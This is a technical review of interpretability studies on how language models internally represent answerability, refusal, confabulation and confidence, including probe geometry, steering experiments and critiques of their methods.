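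The residual stream is a sum, so Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from each attention head and feed-forward block. To find the parts that matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable setting between off and on. They trained the settings to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every setting toward on in one run and toward off in another. Most settings moved in the direction they were pushed. The researchers call the parts that stayed on even when pushed toward off "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed off even when pushed toward on "abstention-promoting". Together these made up about 5% of a typical model.

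The parts of the model that promoted answering tended to come earlier. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. It then reversed sharply if the model abstained. Otherwise, it kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell by too little to change the decision.

The researchers also amplified each group of parts by up to three times:

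| | Declined an answerable question | Answered an unanswerable question |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No change** | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| **Commitment-promoting parts amplified** | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| **Abstention-promoting parts amplified** | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other by a similar amount, as changing the threshold for Δ would. The two groups behaved differently only at much higher strengths. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting parts a thousandfold still left many wrongful answers.

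Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the late correction is too weak to guarantee abstention. The thousandfold result is limited evidence for that, because at such strengths one part's output outweighs nearly everything else in the state, and because a model that answered every question would also have no wrongful abstentions.

The early, commitment-promoting parts seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, as well as pushing it to answer. If they only pushed it to answer, removing them should have led to more abstentions. Instead, removing them flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, and lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. Removing the abstention-promoting parts also mostly turned abstentions into answers, as expected, but the effect was weaker.

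The model loses some of the information these parts carry when it adds everything together. A small classifier that read their contributions separately made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for both the sign of Δ and a classifier of the same kind that read randomly chosen parts.

These experiments test whether a question can be answered, not whether the model holds the answer. Nobody knows who will win an election in 2060, but plenty of people know who made the Volvo B58, whether or not the model does. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their account, so the circuit doesn't explain recall failures.

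### Small models that answer by default

Claude declines to answer by default, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that Qwen3-1.7B answers unless something makes it decline.

Of 784 questions, the model got 235 right, got 402 wrong and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, usually with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It answered every question about obscure older facts and got two-thirds of them wrong. A recent date in the question therefore seems to trigger the refusals, rather than an internal signal that the answer is missing.

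A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features had several for the language of refusal, including one that produces the opening "As", but no comparable feature for *confabulation*, the study's term for a confident wrong answer. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned the topic or phrasing. The study concludes that when the model confabulates, it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. However, the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's states, so it could have missed a signal of confabulation.

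Llama 3.2 3B was more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. The difference probably comes from post-training, since Llama's developers describe a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it gets wrong. The study couldn't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the model families.

The study also pushed Qwen's state along a direction that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. It tested 30 questions of each kind:

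| Original reply | Push | Opened like a refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|
| **Wrong answer** | Towards refusal | 97% | 30% refusals |
| **Right answer** | Towards refusal | 63% | 57% still right, 30% wrong |
| **Refusal** | Away from refusal | 0% | 77% wrong answers, 17% refusals |
| **Right answer** | Away from refusal | 0% | 93% still right |

For most of the wrong answers in the first row, the model added a cautious opening but still gave an answer. Writing the refusal's opening words into the reply, without changing the internal state, produced about the same share of refusals. A cautious opening therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the model will decline to answer.

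In the third row, at most two of the 30 refusals became right answers. The study concludes from this that suppressing a refusal doesn't reveal hidden knowledge. But these questions are a poor test of that, because they concern events after the training data ended, and the model had probably never seen most of the answers. When Tao and colleagues blocked "unsure", they found that the model does sometimes refuse questions it can answer.

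### Predicting success before the answer

To be useful, a warning that the model doesn't know an answer would have to concern the particular fact and come before the model starts to write. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that familiarity with a name can't be enough to provide such a warning. Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of the 3,669 people, films, cities and songs in their data. If the model knows a film's director but not its release year, a signal that depends only on the film's title will be wrong about one of them.

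The researchers trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of an unfinished statement, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". The probes distinguished known from "forgotten" facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The signal appeared early in training in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but the researchers did not find it in one with 70 million.

Distinguishing known from forgotten facts is easier than it sounds because of how they were labeled. The labels considered only the correct tokens that were either among the model's 500 most probable or in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary. A fact counted as known if most of these tokens were in the first group, and as forgotten if most were in the second. The model could therefore get a "known" fact wrong. The AUROC was also calculated over all the facts together, so it may still partly reflect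 familiarity with the name or the type of fact. Accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when other facts about the same subject came before the statement, but only to 79% after an unrelated sentence.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used actual answers to label the questions. They took a model's average state at the end of questions it went on to answer correctly and subtracted its average state for the ones it got wrong:

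w = average state before right answers − average state before wrong answers

A new question's score is how far its state lies along w. They calculated w from trivia questions and tested it on other subjects, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier that had access only to the question's text. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

| Test questions | Internal direction | Text classifier |
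|---|---:|---:|
| **Trivia** | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| **Which country a city is in** | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| **When a notable person was born** | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| **Who won an Olympic event** | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| **Simple sums** | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| **School maths problems** | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better in five of the six models, so a high AUROC there may only show that some questions look hard. The internal direction did better on most new subjects, which is stronger evidence that the direction reflects something about the model. But it was little better than guessing on maths problems that need several steps, perhaps because the model hasn't worked through those steps by the end of the question.

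Some of what the direction measures still looks like familiarity. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Darwin's and Einstein's had the highest scores. Among those it got wrong, one of the highest scores was for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth it dated ten years too late. But familiarity with a name can't explain the success on sums.

The researchers also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those replies had especially low scores, so a direction like this could partly be predicting refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested for this in Llama 3.2 3B, using probes for correctness on questions about subjects of varying popularity. The probes beat classifiers based on the prompt by 24.9 percentage points, and by 20.8 points with refusals excluded. The lead was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for a Qwen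 model larger than the Llama model. Model size therefore doesn't explain the difference, and a strong advance signal in one model doesn't guarantee one in another.

When a model reasons before answering, researchers have more time to examine its internal states before it states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applied a probe to these states 48 tokens into the reasoning. Among the 412 replies that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so the figure is not very precise.

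### Does altering the signal alter the answer?

The made-up answers about Wilson Brown and Michael Batkin suggest that these signals mainly control whether the model answers. Steering removed the refusal but couldn't supply a fact the model didn't have. Steering Qwen away from refusal left 93% of its right answers intact. *Abstention geometry* supports this interpretation with its finding that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

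The Qwen result is less informative than it looks because the push came too late to test whether the signal affects recall. It came after the last of the model's 28 layers, when any fact had already reached the final state and only the choice of the first token remained. The rest of the reply followed from that token.

Ferrando and colleagues intervened much earlier, at the name itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that move facts to the end of the question normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, while adding the known-name feature increased it. Adding a random vector of the same length didn't have these effects.

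So an early familiarity signal probably influences both whether the model answers and how much it retrieves. A false "unknown" signal could then prevent the model from recalling a fact it holds. This would explain why refusals and missing facts so often occur together, even though they are different things. The attention measurements don't prove this, because they don't show whether the steered model could still pick the right answer from a list.

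Changing the decision to answer while leaving the held answer intact would be a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require changing the held answer without affecting the decision. In the nearest attempt, pushing Qwen along its direction for correctness produced only a few scattered changes, which were much the same whichever way it was pushed.

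## Comparing the direction for knowing with the direction for saying

Llama 3.1 8B was asked how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must be the same. These conditions contradict each other, but the model worked through the problem and answered 1,170. One probe on the model's internal states classified the problem as unsolvable, while another correctly predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

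The example comes from *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, one of several studies with the same basic design:

1. Train one probe to predict what is true, or whether the model will get the answer right.
2. Train another probe to predict what the model says.
3. Compare the directions that the two probes use.
4. Steer the model along each direction.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions a and b is

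cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between the direction for knowing and the direction for saying is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers often take a cosine near 0 as a sign that the model represents knowing and saying separately.

### Unsolvable maths problems

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* used 313 solvable problems, from school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. The knowing probe learned whether each problem was solvable, and the saying probe whether the response treated it as solvable, according to another language model that read it. These are the results for seven models:

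| Model | AUROC of knowing probe | AUROC of saying probe | Cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B** | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 |
| **Qwen3 4B Instruct** | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| **Qwen3 4B Thinking** | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 |
| **Qwen3 30B Instruct** | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| **Qwen3 30B Thinking** | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

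The directions are distinct, as the study concludes, with angles of about 50° to 75° between them, but they still overlap substantially. Even the widest angle has a cosine of 0.255, whereas the cosine of two random directions in a space with d dimensions is typically only about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d is 4,096.

The researchers then added hints to the prompts. With the stronger hint, a statement that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the saying probe's result alone changed in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. The knowing probe's result alone changed in 8% to 13%, and both changed in 7% to 20%. A milder hint gave a similar pattern in most models, but in Llama the two probes' results changed about equally often. The researchers take this as evidence that hints mainly change what a model says about a problem rather than what it knows.

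Two features of the design favour that result. First, the researchers trained each probe on responses to all the prompts together. A hint doesn't change whether a problem is solvable, so the knowing probe could fit its labels better by ignoring whatever the hint changed, while the saying probe had to track it. Second, 81% of the knowing probe's training examples were unsolvable, so it probably classified most of the unsolvable problems correctly before the hint, which would leave few classifications to change.

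### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a model's accuracy with its stated confidence. They asked the model each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it was right from its internal state before it answered. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

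Subtracting average states also gave one direction for stated confidence (high minus low) and one for accuracy (high minus low). The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to solve the problem as well. In the second case, questions that drew high confidence tended to produce states more like those for questions the model got wrong.

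Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging it. But the written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, because they took the internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The combined prompt also told the model to give its confidence before solving the problem. Adding the instruction to solve the problem must have changed the states in some other way.

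Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also found nearly perpendicular directions in Gemma 4 31B, one for whether an answer was correct and one for whether the model would give it. The model answered multiple-choice questions and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Just after the model had answered, and before the prompt mentioned this decision, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66, and the cosine between the two probes' directions was −0.01. At the end of the question, a probe for the decision reached just 0.68, so most of the signal for the decision appeared only once the model had answered.

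### Right options and chosen options

The maths study borrowed its design from Park, Pyun and Jo's *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025). They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the knowing probe was 19.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B's own answers and 21.3 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B's. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes about age, it was 29.3 points more accurate than Llama's answers and 9.3 points more accurate than Qwen's. On five tests of knowledge, from school subjects to medical research, the difference ranged only from −0.6 to +3.4 points.

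The small difference on tests of knowledge doesn't rule out recall failures, because models that fail to recall an answer can often still pick it out in a multiple-choice question, as Calderon and colleagues found.

The large differences may partly reflect what the probe learned about the tests. For about half of the stereotype questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't contain the answer. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases. A probe trained on thousands of labeled examples can learn how often that option is right, even if the model has no matching unexpressed belief.

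Park and colleagues also measured the angles between whole sets of directions, because a probe for a multiple-choice question has one direction for each option. The mean angle was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the later ones, compared with an average of 88.7° for random sets. But the readings from the two sets were still fairly similar. They scored 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, while readings along random directions scored 0.2 or less. Park and colleagues point out that directions at right angles can still give correlated readings.

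### Why a right angle doesn't show separate mechanisms

In a hypothetical model whose internal state is two numbers, x and y, the knowing probe has weights (1, 0), so it reads x, and the saying probe has weights (0, 1), so it reads y. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0. But if x and y have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, perhaps because the same earlier layer produces both, the probes' readings also have a correlation of 0.9.

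Two probes can also point in nearly the same direction and give uncorrelated readings. Probes with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) on x and y have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their readings have zero correlation if x and y are uncorrelated and y has ten times the standard deviation of x.

A more informative measure takes account of how the states vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, the weighted cosine is

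cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two readings, so it is 0.9 in the first example and 0 in the second. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used it to predict how well a probe trained in one domain would work in another. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%, and as little as 1% under some conditions.

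The angle also depends on how researchers find the directions. If they subtract averages instead of training probes in the first example, the direction for x becomes (1, 0.9) and the direction for y becomes (0.9, 1), because questions with a high x also tend to have a high y. The cosine is then 0.99 instead of 0, even though the states are the same. Miao and Ungar used trained probes for the figure below 0.04 and subtracted averages for +0.26 and −0.63, so the first figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

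A similar contrast appears in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained probes for six kinds of self-assessment in five models. No two probe directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.25, and the paper concludes that the six are structurally independent. But a single shared direction explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the differences between averages.

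A network may even benefit from storing closely related things at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), very small networks learned to store four features in two dimensions. The features formed two pairs whose members always occurred together, and the networks tended to store the members of each pair at right angles.

Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions that predicted accuracy with ten that predicted stated confidence. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets of readings was 0.40. Removing all ten accuracy directions from the states left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its original R², and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. These checks largely resolve the concern about correlated readings.

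However, stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in these models. Probes that predict two weakly related quantities well must give weakly related readings, whatever mechanism produces those quantities. The geometry may therefore reflect only the gap between accuracy and stated confidence. The same applies to Park and colleagues' finding that the angles in Llama were larger on tests where the knowing probe and the model disagreed more often (rank correlation 0.98). The two probes have to differ more when the right options differ more from the chosen ones.

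### What the labels mean

The label "unsolvable" describes the licence-plate problem, and nobody checked whether Llama had concluded that it was unsolvable. As with the economic statistics, the probe may have combined clues, such as "different letters" and "must be the same", that Llama itself never put together.

The knowing probe also had a more direct clue. The researchers used one of the prompts only with unsolvable problems, and it included a warning that the problem probably contained a contradiction or lacked some information. Because the probe was trained on all the prompts together, it could classify those examples correctly from the prompt alone.

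Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar problem because it represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain. The evidence comes from 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 had no knowable answer, for example because they were subjective or about the future. A probe at the end of the question distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, but a probe for correct abstention reached only 74.1%. The model abstained on 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones.

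On average, the answerability probe gave slightly lower scores to the unanswerable questions that the model tried to answer than to those it declined. The opposite should have happened if the probe measured the model's own estimate of whether it could answer. The probe may have detected a type of question rather than whether the model holds the answer.

Labels based on a model's own success, such as Miao and Ungar's accuracy label, avoid part of this problem because they differ between models, as a measure of knowledge should. But they still describe the model's performance rather than its beliefs about that performance, so a probe might predict success from signs that the question is easy.

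The saying probe has a different weakness, because the model may already have written what the probe is supposed to predict. In the maths study, the researchers trained it on 20 tokens spread evenly through each response. If a model writes "this problem has no solution" halfway through, the probe's task is easy from then on. In DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, the saying probe started out worse than the knowing probe, overtook it partway through the reasoning and peaked in the final response. The model may have been forming its decision gradually, but we would also expect this pattern if the probe were detecting a decision already in the text. Kumaran's probe for the later decision doesn't have this weakness, because the model had not yet written its decision or even received the prompt that asked for one.

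### Pushing along each direction

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, tested whether steering could change how well a model solves problems. They selected 423 problems that a model had solved and 423 that it hadn't, matched for length and topic. A probe could predict success with 70% to 75% accuracy from the model's internal state at the end of the problem.

They then pushed the state along the probe's direction. On hard maths problems that the model usually failed, the probe's estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. On problems the model usually solved, pushing the other way lowered the estimate from 0.94 to 0.05, while accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%. They found the same result for logic puzzles, programming and planning.

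The change in the probe's reading doesn't show that the push changed the model's assessment. If the probe has direction d and the researchers add αd to the state h, the reading becomes

(h + αd) · d = h · d + α|d|²

so it has to rise when α is positive, even if no later part of the model uses d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction a network uses to represent a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that reads it, unless there are limits on the lengths of both vectors. A push along a probe's direction could therefore miss the feature almost entirely.

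Even if steering made the model more confident, it might not raise accuracy, because confidence doesn't supply missing knowledge. It would have been better to test whether the steered model stated higher confidence or abstained less often, but Sanyal and colleagues measured only the probe's reading and the model's accuracy.

They explain the result with a "two brains" account: a complex system assesses the problem and a simpler one solves it. They measure complexity with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. The ratio was 34 to 44 for states at the end of the problem and 16 to 18 for states during the solution. But the first set of states comes from questions and the second from worked solutions, and these two kinds of text could easily give different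 ratios without separate systems. A simpler process can also respond to a more complex one, so a difference in complexity doesn't show that the two are independent.

*The Confidence Manifold*, by contrast, found that steering along a direction for correctness changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points, while steering along random directions had no effect. So the lack of any effect in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment doesn't hold for all such directions.

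The maths study steered models along both directions, with mixed results. In Qwen3 4B, pushing every token along the saying direction, or along the two directions combined, raised abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to between 60% and 80% at high strengths. Pushing only at tokens where the knowing probe gave a probability above 50% that the problem was unsolvable prevented most of this increase, and still made the model abstain more often on unsolvable problems. The combined direction worked best in Qwen3 4B and the knowing direction in Qwen3 30B. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on abstention.

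The Qwen results show that these directions can influence what a model says, but don't separate knowing from saying. In Qwen3 30B, the two directions have a cosine of 0.65, so a push along the knowing direction also moves the model about two-thirds as far along the saying direction. This overlap may be why the knowing direction worked there.

Park and colleagues had more success with a method called KAPPA. It reads the knowing probe's score for each option and makes the smallest change to the state that gives the saying probe matching scores. Suppose the knowing probe gives two options 2 and −1, and the saying probe gives them −1 and 2. KAPPA shifts the state until the saying probe also reads 2 and −1. (In the experiments, the researchers multiplied the target scores by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect.)

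On TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowing probe's 76.3%. Qwen2.5 7B gained less, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowing probe reached 80.1%. When Qwen had to write its own answers, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%. These results show that the saying directions affect the model's choice. They are weaker evidence that the model already held the right answers, because the knowing probe might have learned the conventions of the test.

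Miao and Ungar used a similar correction for stated confidence. A probe estimated how likely the model was to solve each problem, and they chose the strength of the push that would, on average, make the model state that number. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5 7B. (These are reductions of 3.4 to 10.6 times, not the four to seven times that the paper states.)

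The researchers could have achieved good calibration by reporting the probe's estimate directly, so the improvement doesn't show that the model can use its own accuracy signal. The effects of the pushes are more informative. In Mistral, they moved average stated confidence on maths problems from 64.7% down to 23.1% or up to 99.0%, and directions from maths problems also worked on trivia.

To find the steering direction, Miao and Ungar compared the model's states on the same question under different instructions, one of which told it that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. Because the question's difficulty stayed the same, the direction should mostly reflect how confident the model was told to sound, which makes it a good candidate for a direction that controls only saying. But in the main experiments, the steered model rated its confidence without solving anything,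 so those experiments couldn't show whether steering reduces accuracy. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that had to both solve the problem and rate its confidence, accuracy fell as the effect on stated confidence grew.

Kumaran's steering experiment avoids that problem because the model had already given its answer before it was steered. The experiment used one direction for stated confidence and another for the probability of the answer's token. The two overlapped, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that mattered, so Kumaran removed the overlap and steered the model along what remained of each. Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, so its willingness to stand by an answer can change while the answer stays the same.

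This result withstands the objections better than the other steering results, but it is still only half of a dissociation. Removing the overlap made the two directions perpendicular, but as the two-number example shows, perpendicular directions can carry much of the same information. Pushing the model along what remained of the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained. The experiment measured only the decision to abstain, so the steered model might also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

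## How a stated confidence is computed

Kumaran's steering changed whether Gemma 4 kept an answer, but it didn't show where the model's stated confidence comes from. When a model says it is 90% sure, it may be reporting how readily it produced the answer (a first-order account) or the result of a separate evaluation of the finished answer (a second-order account). The model might make this evaluation only when someone asks for a rating, or it might already have a rating by the time it finishes answering.

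### The token after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues studied both questions, mainly by testing Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia. The model first answered a question. The researchers then gave it a prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break, a list of ten confidence ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". The model had to give a rating without any reasoning. Its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

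The line break matters because a language model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens. At the line break, these include the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, which comes later. If the model computes its confidence only when a rating is requested, its state at the line break shouldn't contain one.

The researchers intervened in four ways:

1. **Steering.** They took the average state for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't simply separate right from wrong. They then pushed the model's state up or down this direction on 200 other questions.
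2. **Patching.** They replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, so the model could no longer tell what it had answered, and its confidence fell to the lowest rating. They then restored one original state at a time.
3. **Noising.** They replaced a single state with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers, to see whether the rating depended on it.
4. **Swapping.** They copied a state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the reverse. As a comparison, they also swapped states between questions with similar ratings.

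They did this at the line break, at the very next token as a control, and at the final colon, where the model produces its rating:

| | Line break | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering** | Moved the rating, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Moved the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| **Patching** | Restored 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | Restored none | Restored nearly all of it after layer 30 |
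| **Noising** | Partly disrupted the rating, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partly disrupted the rating after layer 30 |
| **Swapping** | Moved the rating towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | No effect | Moved the rating towards the donor's, at later layers |

The effects appear in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon, which fits the idea that the model stores a rating just after the answer and retrieves it later. The swaps are the most persuasive evidence, because the rating moves towards that of the question the state came from even though the question and answer in the prompt stay the same. If the state held only the content of the other answer, swapping it in should have caused much the same disruption whatever that answer's rating.

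The control also supports this reading. A probe can read confidence from the next token too, but changing the state there has no effect, so the model doesn't seem to use that copy.

The stronger steering in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments moved the model's states slightly outside their natural range, although the paper reports that the interventions stayed within it. The steered states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.995 to the originals, while 90% of natural pairs fall between about 0.997 and 1.000. But the same steering moved the next token's state just as far without changing the rating, so general damage can't explain the results.

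### Cutting the route

A fifth experiment used attention blocking, which stops one token from attending to another, and a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed it in about 20% of cases, with the effect at earlier layers, 22–28. These results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

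The line break isn't the only route. With the original prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them can pass the information along. Stopping every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. Letting only the line break attend to it still changed 40%, and stopping all later tokens from attending to the line break changed only about 20%.

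Kumaran and colleagues call the stored rating the dominant pathway in the settings they studied. Their results show that it contributes, but "dominant" is harder to justify when most ratings survive without it. The model could also do some of the evaluation at the instruction tokens, which come after the answer and can attend to it directly. Blocking only the colon's attention to the answer doesn't rule that out.

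### How much of the rating is fluency

To compare stated confidence with verbal fluency, the researchers summarised the answer's token probabilities by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the model's internal state at the line break explained another 38%. For comparison, the rating that the model gave the same answer in an earlier run explained about 40%.

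In a separate analysis, a probe explained about 75% of the variance in stated confidence from the line break, but only about 20% from the position just before the answer, where interventions did not change the rating.

This is good evidence that a stated confidence is more than a readout of the answer's token probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the rest is unrelated to fluency, because the comparison is between six summary numbers and a state with 5,376 numbers. That state could include other information about how the model produced the answer, such as how close a rival answer was. If "Paris" narrowly beat "London", the six summary numbers may not show that "London" was the competitor.

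Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the answer's token probability predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The stated confidence for the same answers scored 0.702, which is better than token probability after the bare question but worse than it after the original prompt. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probabilities while Gemma was generating its answers, which is the more favourable setting, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain why the probabilities accounted for only 10%.

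Token probability reflects more than how smooth the wording is. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models images and asked them to choose between two answers, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. If the logit margin, the gap between the two answers' logits, reflects the visual evidence, then as the images get clearer it should grow when the model is right and shrink when the model is wrong, because a model that misjudges a clear image should favor the wrong answer only slightly.

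In a Qwen 2.5 model, the margin on the contrast task rose with clarity for right answers (slope +8.08) and fell for wrong ones (−1.11). The same pattern appeared in two other visual tasks and a memory task, but not fully in complex visual reasoning. Token probability can therefore reflect the evidence well in a choice between two simple answers, and a stated confidence that differs from it isn't necessarily better informed.

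### Other models and other questions

The main results concern short factual answers. The researchers found that the line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had less effect there. It also played a similar role in Gemma when the model gave ratings from 0 to 100, and when the questions were maths problems or exam questions from many subjects. On the exam questions, swaps worked mostly for raising low ratings, not for lowering high ones. Gemma wrote out no reasoning in these tests, so the maths result concerns confidence in an answer, not in written steps.

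Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, did reason in writing before it answered trivia questions. Patching and swapping again pointed to the line break, but noising the state there had no effect. Information about confidence, as measured by a probe, built up through the reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the model could probably use the information there instead. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to explain.

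### Partly independent, but no more accurate

In an error-detection study of Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76. Stated confidence might be expected to do better if the model evaluates its answer separately. It was, however, far better than token probability at predicting which of its own answers the model would later reject.

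Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a similar split in four models. The models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, then answered them again with the added option to abstain. Stated confidence and confidence based on token probability had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure helped predict whether a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other, but stated confidence predicted less accurately whether an answer was right.

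The researchers also probed Gemma's state just before it chose an option, and found a lot of information about how confident it would be but little about whether it would be right. The probes explained 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The probability-based measure had an AUROC of 0.62.

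This result differs from the one for trivia questions, where the state before the answer mattered little for stated confidence. This is probably because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the possible answers, so the model can evaluate them before it picks one. With an open question, the model has no answer to evaluate until it has written one. In support of this, the probes found almost nothing at the end of the multiple-choice question, before the options appeared.

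Steering at the position before the choice changed Gemma's abstention rate from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers. However, they measured that shift partly by the probability of the abstain option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. Their measure of the cause therefore nearly includes the outcome itself, so the 67% figure provides little evidence about the mechanism.

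### Standing by an answer

The same pattern appears when the model has already answered and only has to decide whether to show its answer to a user. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models. For confidence based on token probability, there was no reliable difference between the two.

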